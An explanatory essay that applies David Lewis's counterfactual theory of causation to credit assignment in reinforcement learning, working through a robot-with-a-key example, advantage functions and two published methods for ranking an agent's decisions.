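# Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

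## What is credit assignment, and why is it hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent makes a decision, its surroundings change, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to the reward. This is hard because the reward often comes long after the decisions that led to it, and as a single number for all of them.

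One proposal for settling the matter comes from the philosophers David Hume, in the eighteenth century, and David Lewis, in the twentieth. They explained causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. On their view, a decision caused a reward if the reward would not have come without it. To judge this proposal, we need some basic reinforcement learning vocabulary and an example small enough to work out by hand.

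### A robot, a key and two doors

A robot is trying to get a prize. It first takes a key (K) or leaves it (N), each with probability 0.5. If it has the key, it tries door A with probability 0.8 and door B otherwise. Without the key, it always tries door B. Door A yields the prize with probability 0.9 and door B with probability 0.3. The run ends after the robot tries one door, and the reward is 1 if it gets the prize and 0 otherwise.

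The standard model for a task like this is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for what follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* packs the rule into one function,

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s',\ R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a\},$$

which is the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot with the key at door A, the probability of ending with reward 1 is 0.9. The word "Markov" stands for a demand on the states: each must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state that recorded only "standing at the doors" would be no good, since how things go from there depends on whether the robot has the key. So the robot needs three states before the end: the start, the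 doors with the key, and the doors without it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The robot's policy has $\pi(K \mid \text{start}) = 0.5$ and $\pi(A \mid \text{key}) = 0.8$. This isn't a very good policy, because a robot that always took the key and then tried door A would win nine times in ten.

One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is what the episode pays from a given step onwards:

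$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and sets how far ahead the agent looks. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the robot would have no reason to get the key, which brings no reward by itself. The example uses $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting, so the return from the start is 1 or 0 and the expected return is the probability of winning.

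### What a decision is worth

The value of a state is the return to expect from there if the agent follows its policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The action-value fixes the next action too, and leaves the policy to choose everything after it:

$$q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a]$$

A state's value is the average of its action-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. That makes it easy to work backwards from the doors:

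$$v(\text{key}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$
$$v(\text{no key}) = 0.3$$
$$v(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.78 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

Taking the key brings no reward of its own, so the action-value of K is the value of the state it leads to, which is 0.78. The action-value of N is 0.3. Overall, the robot wins 54 episodes in 100.

The advantage compares an action with what the policy gets on average in the same state:

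$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s, a) = q_\pi(s, a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an action's advantage as how much better the action is than average. The average weights each action by the policy's probability of choosing it, so the advantages in any state, weighted the same way, sum to zero.

| State | Action | Policy's probability | Action-value | Advantage |
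|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | K | 0.5 | 0.78 | +0.24 |
| Start | N | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Key | Door A | 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Key | Door B | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.48 |
| No key | Door B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Door B offers the same 0.3 chance whether or not the robot has the key, but its advantage is −0.48 with the key and zero without it, because with the key the robot usually does something better. The advantage of K, taking the key, also depends on what the robot does later. If the robot with the key always went to door B, taking the key would be worth 0.3, the same as leaving it, and its advantage would be zero. If it always went to door A, taking the key would be worth 0.9. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that picking up a key means little if the policy doesn't then open the door.

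### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem in 1961 with board games in mind. A game of chess ends in a single result, a win or a loss, but a machine makes a vast number of internal decisions along the way. The problem is how a learning machine should divide the credit for a win among those decisions.

A simple way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this could work in machines whose decisions are nearly independent of one another, but that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. Equal division can also reward bad decisions. If the robot leaves the key, tries door B and finds the prize, half the credit goes to leaving the key, even though that choice cut the robot's chance of winning from 0.54 to 0.3.

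Minsky also cited the failure of a system built by a researcher named Friedberg. It generated random 64-instruction programs and, whenever one worked, made its individual instructions more likely to appear again. The system learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky thought this was because it reinforced instructions one at a time, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

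Later researchers have restated the problem many times, and Pignatelli and colleagues find that the restatements share an informal idea of credit but differ in their mathematics. Even the informal versions differ a little. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look forward from an action to measure its influence on future rewards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, look back from an outcome and ask how relevant the earlier choices were, given that it happened. The action-value answers the forward question, but it is much less clear whether it also answers the backward one. Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, judge that a precise formal account of the problem "remains elusive".

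Meanwhile, the number of decisions behind one reward has grown. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, often with a single reward at the end for a correct answer or a finished task. Each token, the word fragment the model produces at each step, can count as an action. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, an answer to a hard competition mathematics problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, and a task in which the model uses tools takes from ten to over a hundred turns. Some common training methods give every token in an episode the same advantage, as in Minsky's equal shares. As a result, Zhang writes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

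### Delay, chance and decisions that do nothing

Three features of a task make credit hard to assign: delay, chance, and actions that make no difference.

Delay makes credit assignment harder because other decisions come between a decision and its reward. Arumugam and Griffiths isolate this effect with the umbrella problem. An agent sees a weather forecast and chooses whether to take an umbrella. It then makes a long series of choices that affect nothing, whose length the experimenter can set, and at the end it may rain. If it rains, the agent gets a positive reward if it has the umbrella and a negative one if it doesn't. Classic learning methods, including temporal-difference learning, rely on recency to assign credit, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect them to perform worse as the series gets longer. They compare this reliance on recency to the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after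 it, therefore because of it".

The robot's key involves a different kind of delay, because taking it leads to reward only if the robot also chooses well at the doors. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish the two cases. In the umbrella problem, the learner has to ignore what happened between the action and the outcome, whereas with the key it has to recognize that the later choice was part of how the earlier one led to reward. Recency is a poor guide to credit even over the robot's two steps, since taking the key has an advantage of 0.24, twice that of trying door A, which comes later.

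Chance is harder to deal with, since a good result can follow a bad decision. Mesnard and colleagues imagine a girl, Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays rather badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A learner that credits each action with whatever reward comes after it will make all of Alice's moves more likely next time, including her mistakes. Subtracting the result she could have expected beforehand doesn't help much. She knew nothing about Megan and would have put the odds at about even, so the win still exceeds the expected result and her mistakes still get credit.

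A lottery is the extreme case, and Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with one: two people pick numbers, their prospects are identical, and one of them becomes a millionaire. Their idea is to treat nature as a second player whose "moves" are the random transitions, and to give that player an advantage of its own. The return of any episode then splits exactly into parts:

$$G_0 = v_\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left[\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma L_t\right]$$

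Here $L_t$ is luck: the value of the state where the agent actually landed, minus the average value of the states where it might have landed. To apply this to the robot, count finding the prize as landing in a state worth 1 and finding nothing as landing in a state worth 0. At door A, where the average is 0.9, success is then worth only 0.1 of luck, and failure costs 0.9. There are six possible episodes:

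| Episode | Probability | Value at start | Key decision | Door decision | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, door A, prize | 0.36 | 0.54 | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.10 | 1 |
| K, door A, nothing | 0.04 | 0.54 | +0.24 | +0.12 | −0.90 | 0 |
| K, door B, prize | 0.03 | 0.54 | +0.24 | −0.48 | +0.70 | 1 |
| K, door B, nothing | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.24 | −0.48 | −0.30 | 0 |
| N, door B, prize | 0.15 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.70 | 1 |
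| N, door B, nothing | 0.35 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

The bookkeeping does prevent a lucky win at door B from being counted as skill. But taking the key is credited with +0.24 in every episode where it occurs, even when the robot goes on to lose. It gets the same credit in the third row, where the robot picks up the key and then wins through door B, the door it would have tried without the key. Pan and Schölkopf build on the idea that the advantage is the causal effect of an action on the return. That seems fair as a statement about averages, but it leaves open what the key did in any one episode.

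Credit assignment is also hard because some decisions don't affect the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which the first action alone determines the return. Any policy that gets this action right is optimal, so an agent can act optimally without learning that its later choices made no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues regard assigning credit as more demanding than learning to act well, because it includes working out how *necessary* each action was. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an action that lies on the path to a reward, although any alternative would have worked equally well. A typical algorithm still credits the action, which adds noise to learning. In a task with many routes to the goal, there may be no single decision that the agent has to get right.

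Taking the key generally helps the robot, since it raises the chance of the prize from 0.3 to 0.78, but its role in a single episode is less clear. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, point out that it is hard to tell which of a trained policy's many decisions contribute to its reward. They take their test from Hume and Lewis, treating a decision in a particular state as the cause and getting the reward as the effect. In the most common winning episode, the robot took the key, went to door A and found the prize. We can use the test to ask whether taking the key caused the reward in that episode. The robot might have won anyway, since 15 of every 54 wins come without the key.

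## What did Hume and Lewis say a cause is?

In a 1748 book, Hume remarked in passing that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Lewis turned this idea into a theory in 1973, and nearly everything we need to apply the test to the robot comes from him.

### Hume's two definitions

Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what people observe when one thing causes another. A man who sees one billiard ball strike another for the first time sees the first ball move and then the second, but he sees nothing that ties the two movements together. After many such collisions, he comes to expect the second movement when he sees the first, and only then calls them connected. Hume thought this experience supports only a modest definition, that one object causes another if the second follows the first and things like the first are always followed by things like the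 second. He then added, as if it meant the same thing, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

The first definition describes a regularity, in which things of one kind are always followed by things of another. The second is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A regularity can hold when the matching counterfactual is false. If the reading on a barometer falls before every storm, that is a perfect regularity, but the storm would still have come if the needle had stuck. Someone can also believe a counterfactual without believing in a matching regularity. For example, they can believe that the Second World War would not have happened without the Treaty of Versailles, and have no view on whether treaties of that kind always lead to wars.

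Hume didn't develop the second, counterfactual definition. A few lines later he offers a different one, on which a cause is an object followed by another, and whose appearance "always conveys the thought to that ...". He then says that when we call the vibration of a string the cause of a sound, we mean either that similar sounds have always followed similar vibrations, or that the mind expects the sound on noticing the vibration. He says that we have no idea of cause and effect beyond these two, and neither includes what would have happened if the string had been still. Hume scholars usually mean this pair, regularity and expectation, when they speak of his "two definitions". *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!* (Millican, 2024) quotes an earlier version of the pair from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739, and that version has no counterfactual clause.

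Hume doesn't explain why he left the clause undeveloped, but his philosophy suggests a reason. He held that every idea copies an earlier impression, and nobody has an impression of an event that never happened. In *The Self in Deep Ecology* (2019), which is about Hume on causation, Anderson argues that "in other words" has its normal meaning and that the clause just describes the expectation that regular experience produces. This seems right about what Hume intended, though it doesn't make the two definitions equivalent. Later empiricists also avoided counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the main reason was that counterfactuals seemed obscure because they refer to possibilities that never became actual.

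Papers on machine learning often give Hume more credit than this. McNamee and Chockler write that he was the first to identify causation with counterfactual dependence, but they cite the *Treatise*, whose definitions contain no counterfactual. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes the right passage but misdates it to 1739, and presents Hume as a philosopher who centred causation on counterfactual reasoning. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) replaces the part of the passage about regularity with an ellipsis, leaving only the counterfactual. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) more accurately credits Hume with the first mention of the idea and Lewis with its formal version. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is even more careful, associating Hume with the regularity theory and attributing the counterfactual reading to Lewis.

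The mistake matters because a regularity theory would give a different test for credit. We would look across many episodes for a pattern that links taking the key with winning, whereas the counterfactual test is about how a single episode would have gone without the key.

### Lewis's definition, step by step

Lewis first proposed a counterfactual definition of causation at about the age of seventeen, in a term paper for his first philosophy course. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022) quotes it as "Without C, no E, and with C, E". Beebee calls this a bold move for 1958, when philosophers mostly either ignored causation or explained it by regularities. The idea was more familiar in law, where courts had long asked whether a harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act, but Beebee finds no sign that Lewis knew this at the time.

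Lewis published his theory fifteen years later, in *Causation* (1973). He complained that regularity theories have trouble telling a genuine cause from other things that accompany an effect, such as side effects of the real cause. For example, a barometer reading falls because the air pressure falls, but the reading has no influence on the storm. Lewis saw little prospect of repairing these theories and took up Hume's neglected clause instead.

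Lewis began by saying when a counterfactual is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. Lewis believed that the others are just as real as ours, but most philosophers who use the framework don't. He assumed that any two worlds can be ranked by their similarity to the actual world, with ties allowed, and that no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

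Lewis wrote $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C$ for "if A were so, C would be so". This is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C doesn't. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. If there are closest worlds where A holds, the rule is simply that C must hold in all of them.

The second step takes us from statements to events. Let $O(c)$ be the statement that event $c$ occurs. For two distinct events, $e$ depends causally on $c$ if both of these are true:

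$$O(c) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(e) \qquad\qquad \neg O(c) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg O(e)$$

If $c$ and $e$ both occurred, the first condition is automatically true, because the closest world where $c$ occurs is the actual one, and $e$ occurs there. That leaves the second condition, which is Hume's clause that $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. Lewis adopted it as his definition of causal dependence between actual events.

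The definition requires cause and effect to be distinct because an event can depend on one of its parts without being caused by it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that if you had not written "rr", you would not have written "Larry", but writing "rr" doesn't cause writing "Larry", because it is part of it. Likewise, "winning through door A" includes the robot going to door A, so the effect we ask about should just be getting the prize.

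Third, Lewis defines causation in terms of causal chains. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events in which each depends causally on the one before, and $c$ is a cause of $e$ if a causal chain leads from $c$ to $e$. A chain can have just one step, so dependence always implies causation. But Lewis held that there can also be causation without dependence. He needed chains to handle preemption, in which a back-up would have produced the effect if the actual cause had been absent.

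In McNamee and Chockler's shorter version, A causes B if A comes first and B is missing from a possible world without A. Unlike Lewis's definition, theirs has no chains, and it requires the cause to come first, a requirement Lewis deliberately left out. It also refers to "a" possible world, where Lewis refers to the closest ones. Taken literally, that would make almost every event a cause of almost every later event, since some possible world nearly always lacks both. Which events count as causes therefore depends heavily on how we pick out the closest worlds.

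### Keeping the past fixed

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems that Jack would refuse because he is angry. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and would help.

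The second answer relies on backtracking, which means reasoning from a change in the present to a change in the past that would account for it. Lewis accepted that a conversation can make backtracking appropriate for a while. But he thought we normally reason as in the first answer, where the past stays as it was and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. He allowed only this kind of reasoning in his theory of causation.

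If backtracking were allowed, effects would count as causes of their own causes. Suppose a working barometer had given a higher reading. Lewis thought it more natural to say that the barometer would have been wrong than that the air pressure would have been higher. A barometer is small and delicate compared with the weather, so a faulty barometer is a smaller departure from reality than different weather. If the pressure would have been the same, the storm would have been too, so the storm doesn't depend on the reading.

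Lewis rejected the stipulation that causes come before their effects, partly because it doesn't help with side effects. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. He also didn't want a definition to rule out backward causation, which some serious physical hypotheses involve.

If the laws of nature are deterministic, two worlds that obey them and match perfectly at any time match at all times. A world with our past and a different present must therefore break one of our laws somewhere. Lewis accepted this and called the violation a small miracle. In his example, the closest world where President Nixon presses the nuclear button is exactly like ours until shortly beforehand. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, he presses the button, and events follow the ordinary laws from there to a nuclear war.

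The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that this can't be the closest world. A world where Nixon presses the button and a second small miracle stops the signal seems far more like ours, because it has no nuclear war in it. Lewis replied that everyday impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. We should start from the counterfactuals that we know to be true and work out what kind of similarity would make them true. He arrived at four priorities, in order of importance:

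1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match with actual events as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The second priority (exact match) outranks the third (avoiding small miracles), so a small miracle is justified if it keeps the whole past the same as ours. A second miracle that stops the signal would make the future match ours only approximately, which counts for little or nothing, because Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button and his memories would be different.

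### Did the key cause the prize?

The earlier robot example involves too much chance for this version of the theory, so we remove the chance. Door A now always yields the prize and door B never does. The robot's program makes it take the key, then go to door A if it has the key and door B if it doesn't. We also add a light that comes on when the robot picks up the key and affects nothing else. In the actual episode, the robot takes the key, the light comes on, and the robot goes to door A and gets the prize.

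To find out whether taking the key caused the prize, we keep everything the same until just before the robot's first choice. We then make the smallest change that leads it to leave the key, such as flipping one bit in its memory, and let the program and the doors work as usual. The robot goes to door B and gets nothing. The prize depended on taking the key, so taking the key was a cause.

| Supposition | What stays the same | What follows | Does the prize depend on it? |
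|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the key | Everything before the first choice | Door B, no prize | Yes |
| The robot doesn't go to door A | It still has the key | Door B, no prize | Yes |
| The light stays off | It still has the key | Door A, prize | No |

The last two rows would have different answers if we allowed backtracking. This robot never goes to door B with the key, so we might reason that if it had gone to door B, it would not have taken the key. Its earlier choice would then depend on its later one. We might also reason that if the light had stayed off, the robot would not have had the key and so would have missed the prize. The light would then count as a cause of winning. When we keep the past fixed, the bulb fails and the robot still wins in the dark.

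Lewis's fourth priority matters here too. We can imagine a world where the robot leaves the key and a second miracle puts a prize behind door B. That world resembles the actual episode in its reward, which is what a designer cares about most. If this kind of resemblance counted for much, then by this test the reward would usually have come anyway, and hardly any decision would get credit.

The verdict also differs from the one based on the advantage. This robot always takes the key and always goes to door A, so its policy's average value in each state equals the value of the action it takes. Both actions therefore have an advantage of zero, although the robot would not have got the prize without both of them.

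### Why the past and not the future?

Lewis considered building the direction of time into his account of counterfactuals. The rule would be to keep the actual past, make a smooth transition to the supposed event, and let later events follow the laws. He agreed that this gives the right answers in ordinary cases. But it doesn't cover suppositions that aren't about a particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and it rules out backward causation by definition.

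Lewis preferred to explain the direction by the fact that events leave many traces. When Nixon presses the button, he leaves a fingerprint, the tape records the click, the wire warms slightly, and light carrying the image of his finger goes out of the window. One small miracle is enough to make a world depart from ours, but bringing it back into perfect agreement would take a separate miracle to remove each kind of trace. Together these would make a big and varied miracle, and avoiding such miracles is the first priority. So the closest worlds share our past but not our future, even though none of the four priorities mentions past or future.

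In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000), Elga argued that one small miracle is enough after all to make a world with a different past match ours from then on. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at 8:05 it is cooked. Suppose we take the state of the world at 8:05, shift a few molecules in the pan, and run the laws of physics backwards. Without the shift, the egg would uncook and leap back into its shell, which requires a vast number of molecules to move in perfect coordination. The shift disrupts that coordination and the disturbance spreads, so the egg stays in the pan and, as we go further back, cools and rots.

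Forward in time, this is a world where an egg forms out of rotten slime in a pan, gradually becomes fresh and warms up. Gretta remembers cracking it, but she never did. This is extremely unlikely, but it breaks the laws only once, in a tiny region, and the world matches the actual one perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's priorities provide no reason to rank it below the world where Gretta puts the egg back in the fridge. Elga thinks the same is true of many everyday processes, including milk mixing into coffee and glasses shattering.

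The objection seems to me too strong for Lewis's explanation to survive as it stands.

The practice of keeping the past fixed is much less doubtful, since nobody concludes that Gretta would have eaten her egg even if she had never cracked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have since looked for a better explanation of the practice in statistical mechanics or in the nature of agency. The simple rule that Lewis found too narrow is probably enough for credit assignment, because every supposition there is about a decision at a particular step, and a Markov decision process already runs in one direction, from the current state and action to the next state.

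### What the theory leaves open

Lewis restricted his 1973 theory to deterministic worlds because he feared that it could not yet handle every kind of causation that involves chance. He also set other limits, which matter even when chance is not involved.

Lewis's theory covers particular cases, such as whether taking the key caused the prize in one episode, but not general claims such as "taking the key causes winning". Lewis pointed out that sentences of this form are ambiguous. This one could mean that taking the key sometimes causes a win, that every win has taking the key as a cause, or that taking the key causes a win every time. For the original robot, with its chancy doors, the last two are false, since it sometimes wins without the key and sometimes loses with it. An average over many episodes is different from all three, and Lewis's definition doesn't supply one.

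The theory is also vague in places, and Lewis thought it should be, because judgements of similarity are vague and causation inherits that vagueness. The four priorities settle many cases but not all. Lewis thought that in a suitable context it could be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, and in another context that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. Similarly, "if the robot had not gone to door A" could mean that it goes to door B or that it stands still. In a task with hundreds of possible actions, somebody has to choose which alternative is meant.

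Lewis also remarked briefly that control requires two dependences, each over a fairly wide range of alternatives. The outcome has to depend on what I do, and what I do has to depend on which outcome I want. The deterministic robot clearly meets the first condition, since whether it gets the prize depends on its choices. It may not meet the second, because a program that picks up every object in its path would take the key whatever goal its designers had in mind. Taking the key would still be a cause of the prize, but the robot would not control the outcome in Lewis's sense.

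Finally, Lewis's theory treats all causes alike. People tend to single out one cause as "the" cause, perhaps because it is unusual or because someone is to blame for it. Lewis didn't try to explain how they choose. He wanted a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how broad this concept is with an example in which someone's flowers die while they are on holiday. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. On Lewis's later view, which allows for causation by things that don't happen, both failures to water the flowers are causes of their death, and we don't mention the Queen's because it is hardly ever relevant.

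The robot's prize also has many causes. It depends on the robot taking the key and going to door A, but also on someone charging the battery and someone putting the prize there. If we count only the robot's own decisions, two causes remain, and Lewis's definition gives us no way to say that one contributed more than the other.

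## How has the theory been turned into a score for an agent's decisions?

McNamee and Chockler replace Lewis's yes-or-no verdict with a number, so one decision can count for more than another. A trained policy may make hundreds of decisions in an episode, and they suspected that many matter so little that the agent could act at random instead. They wanted to identify the decisions that do matter, which would leave a much simpler policy to inspect. The method treats the policy as a black box, so a user must be able to run it but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

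### The score

Suppose the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. The score of that decision is

$$C(s_t, a_t) = V_{a_t}(s_0) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{rand}}(a' \mid s_t)\, V_{a'}(s_0)$$

The first term is the expected return from the start state $s_0$ if the agent takes $a_t$ at step $t$ and follows its policy at every other step. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the expected return if the agent instead draws its action at step $t$ at random, with probability $\pi_{\text{rand}}(a' \mid s_t)$ of drawing $a'$.

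For the robot with the key and the two doors, taking the key gives a 0.78 chance of the prize. If a random choice takes the key half the time, it gives $0.5 \times 0.78 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. The score for taking the key is

$$C(\text{start}, K) = 0.78 - 0.54 = 0.24$$

This score equals the advantage of taking the key only because the robot's policy at the start is a coin flip. The two measures differ for the deterministic robot. Both of its decisions have an advantage of zero but a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the score identifies the same two causes as Lewis's test.

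Door A in the original example is harder to score because the formula measures returns from the start, and the robot reaches the doors with the key only half the time. Once it has the key, door A gives a 0.9 chance of the prize and a random door gives 0.6, a difference of 0.3. If it has no key, it tries door B in either case, with a 0.3 chance of the prize. Measured from the start, choosing door A whenever the robot has the key gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and choosing a random door instead gives $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. The difference is 0.15, which is the chance of reaching the state (0.5) times the difference in action-value (0.3).

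The same multiplication follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard result that goes back to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives it in this form, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$J^{\pi'} - J^{\pi} = \sum_{h} \sum_{x} d_h^{\pi}(x) \sum_{a} \left(\pi'_h(a \mid x) - \pi_h(a \mid x)\right) Q_h^{\pi'}(x, a)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected return, $d_h^{\pi}(x)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $h$, and $Q_h^{\pi'}$ is the action-value under $\pi'$. If the two policies differ in only one state at one step, the terms for all other states and steps are zero. If the robot chooses door A under $\pi'$ and a random door under $\pi$, the sum is $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.15$.

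McNamee and Chockler's notation doesn't settle whether door A should score 0.15 or 0.3. The $s_0$ in the formula suggests 0.15. However, they say they estimated scores by a procedure similar to an earlier method, which ignores runs that never visit the state, and this suggests 0.3. Taking the key scores 0.24, so door A ranks below it on the first reading and above it on the second.

### A rival from software debugging

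The earlier method comes from *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which Chockler also worked on. The method adapts spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique for finding bugs in software. A programmer runs a program on many tests and records which lines of code ran in each test and whether the test passed. A line that runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones is a likely place for the bug.

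Pouget and colleagues look at states instead of lines of code. They run the policy many times and interfere with it at random. When the agent first reaches a state in a run, there is a fixed chance that it will take a default action there for the rest of that run, in place of its own choice. This chance was 20% in most of their experiments, and the usual default was to repeat the previous action. A run passes if it meets some condition, such as a reward of at least 0.8. For each state, four counters record how many runs

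- kept the agent's own action and passed ($k_p$)
- kept the agent's own action and failed ($k_f$)
- replaced the action and passed ($r_p$)
- replaced the action and failed ($r_f$).

Runs that never visit the state don't count towards any of them. Pouget and colleagues then apply four formulas from the debugging literature. One of these, called Ochiai, can be adapted to score important decisions as follows:

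$$\frac{k_p}{\sqrt{(k_p + r_p)(k_p + k_f)}}$$

The result is high when keeping the agent's own action and passing usually go together.

To see how this works, take a better robot that always takes the key and then tries door A, with the original 0.9 and 0.3 chances at the doors. Suppose we make 1,000 runs and give each decision a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. The expected counts are:

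| State | Kept, passed | Kept, failed | Replaced, passed | Replaced, failed | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 672 | 128 | 114 | 86 | 0.85 |
| Key | 648 | 72 | 108 | 72 | 0.88 |
| No key | 24 | 56 | 6 | 14 | 0.49 |

The formula above swaps the passes and failures in the one Pouget and colleagues print, which programmers use to find bugs. As printed, their formula would score the state without the key highest, at 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the start and 0.22 for the doors with the key. The robot has no choice to make without the key, so they presumably intended a swap like this.

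Even after the swap, the state without the key scores 0.49, although its decision makes no difference. Comparing success rates correctly gives a difference of zero, because without the key the robot wins 30% of the time whether or not we replace its decision. The difference is 0.3 for the door decision with the key and 0.27 for the decision at the start. McNamee and Chockler's formula gives 0.3 for both. Our figure for the start is lower because we sometimes replace the later door decision too, whereas the formula changes only one decision at a time.

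McNamee and Chockler call the fault-localisation ranking non-causal. However, causaLens, the company where they both worked, announced the earlier paper in a piece titled *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), which calls the method "causality-enabled fault localization". Both descriptions are partly right. Ochiai measures association, but the association comes from an experiment that replaces actions at random, so it partly reflects the effects of those actions. This may help explain why the two rankings performed so similarly.

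### The pruning test

Working out the exact ranking would take far too much computation for any realistic policy, so both papers test their rankings indirectly, with pruned policies. A pruned policy keeps the agent's own actions in the top-ranked states and uses replacement actions everywhere else, with no retraining. If the ranking is good, the pruned policy should recover most of the original reward while keeping the agent's own actions in only a few states.

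Pouget and colleagues tried this in MiniGrid, in a small grid world where the agent has to find the gap in a wall. The pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward with 49% of the states restored, compared with 99% when they restored states in random order. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the figures were 31% and 65%. The CartPole agent used its own policy on only 22% of steps, so most of its decisions were dispensable.

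The results on 23 Atari games were more mixed. In Pong, 21% of the states were enough to recover 90% of the reward. In StarGunner the figure was 40%, but the agent spent 99% of its steps in those states, so pruning removed almost nothing from its play. In six games, the pruned policy never reached 90%. One problem was that agents entered states that the ranking runs had never visited, where they had to use the default action. In Boxing, these made up 75% of the states they visited.

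McNamee and Chockler tested their score in twenty MiniGrid environments where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, with random actions as the replacements. The causal ranking performed about as well as fault localisation. McNamee and Chockler call the results preliminary and argue that their approach is still more direct and easier to interpret. The pruning test doesn't measure this benefit, but the claim seems right, since a score of 0.24 means 24 more wins per hundred episodes, while an Ochiai score of 0.88 has no comparable meaning.

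The test provides some causal evidence, because the experimenters change the agent's decisions and see what happens to the reward. If the agent still succeeds when it acts at random in half the states, then it didn't need its own decisions in those states, at least on average. It is much harder to draw conclusions about any single decision. The better robot wins 45% of the time when it acts at random in both places. Restoring only its decision to take the key, or only its choice of door, raises this to 60%, and restoring both raises it to 90%. The test would therefore give the same results whether a ranking put the key or the door first.

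Changing one decision can also change which states the agent reaches later. Pouget and colleagues found that restoring a decision sometimes made a pruned policy worse, because it led the agent to states where other decisions were still replaced. Their graphs don't show these drops, since each point gives the best result with that share of states restored or a smaller one. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which studies agents that vary how much they compute before acting, describes a way to isolate one decision by changing it in a saved state and having the agent follow the same policy afterwards in every comparison. This would test McNamee and Chockler's score more directly than pruning.

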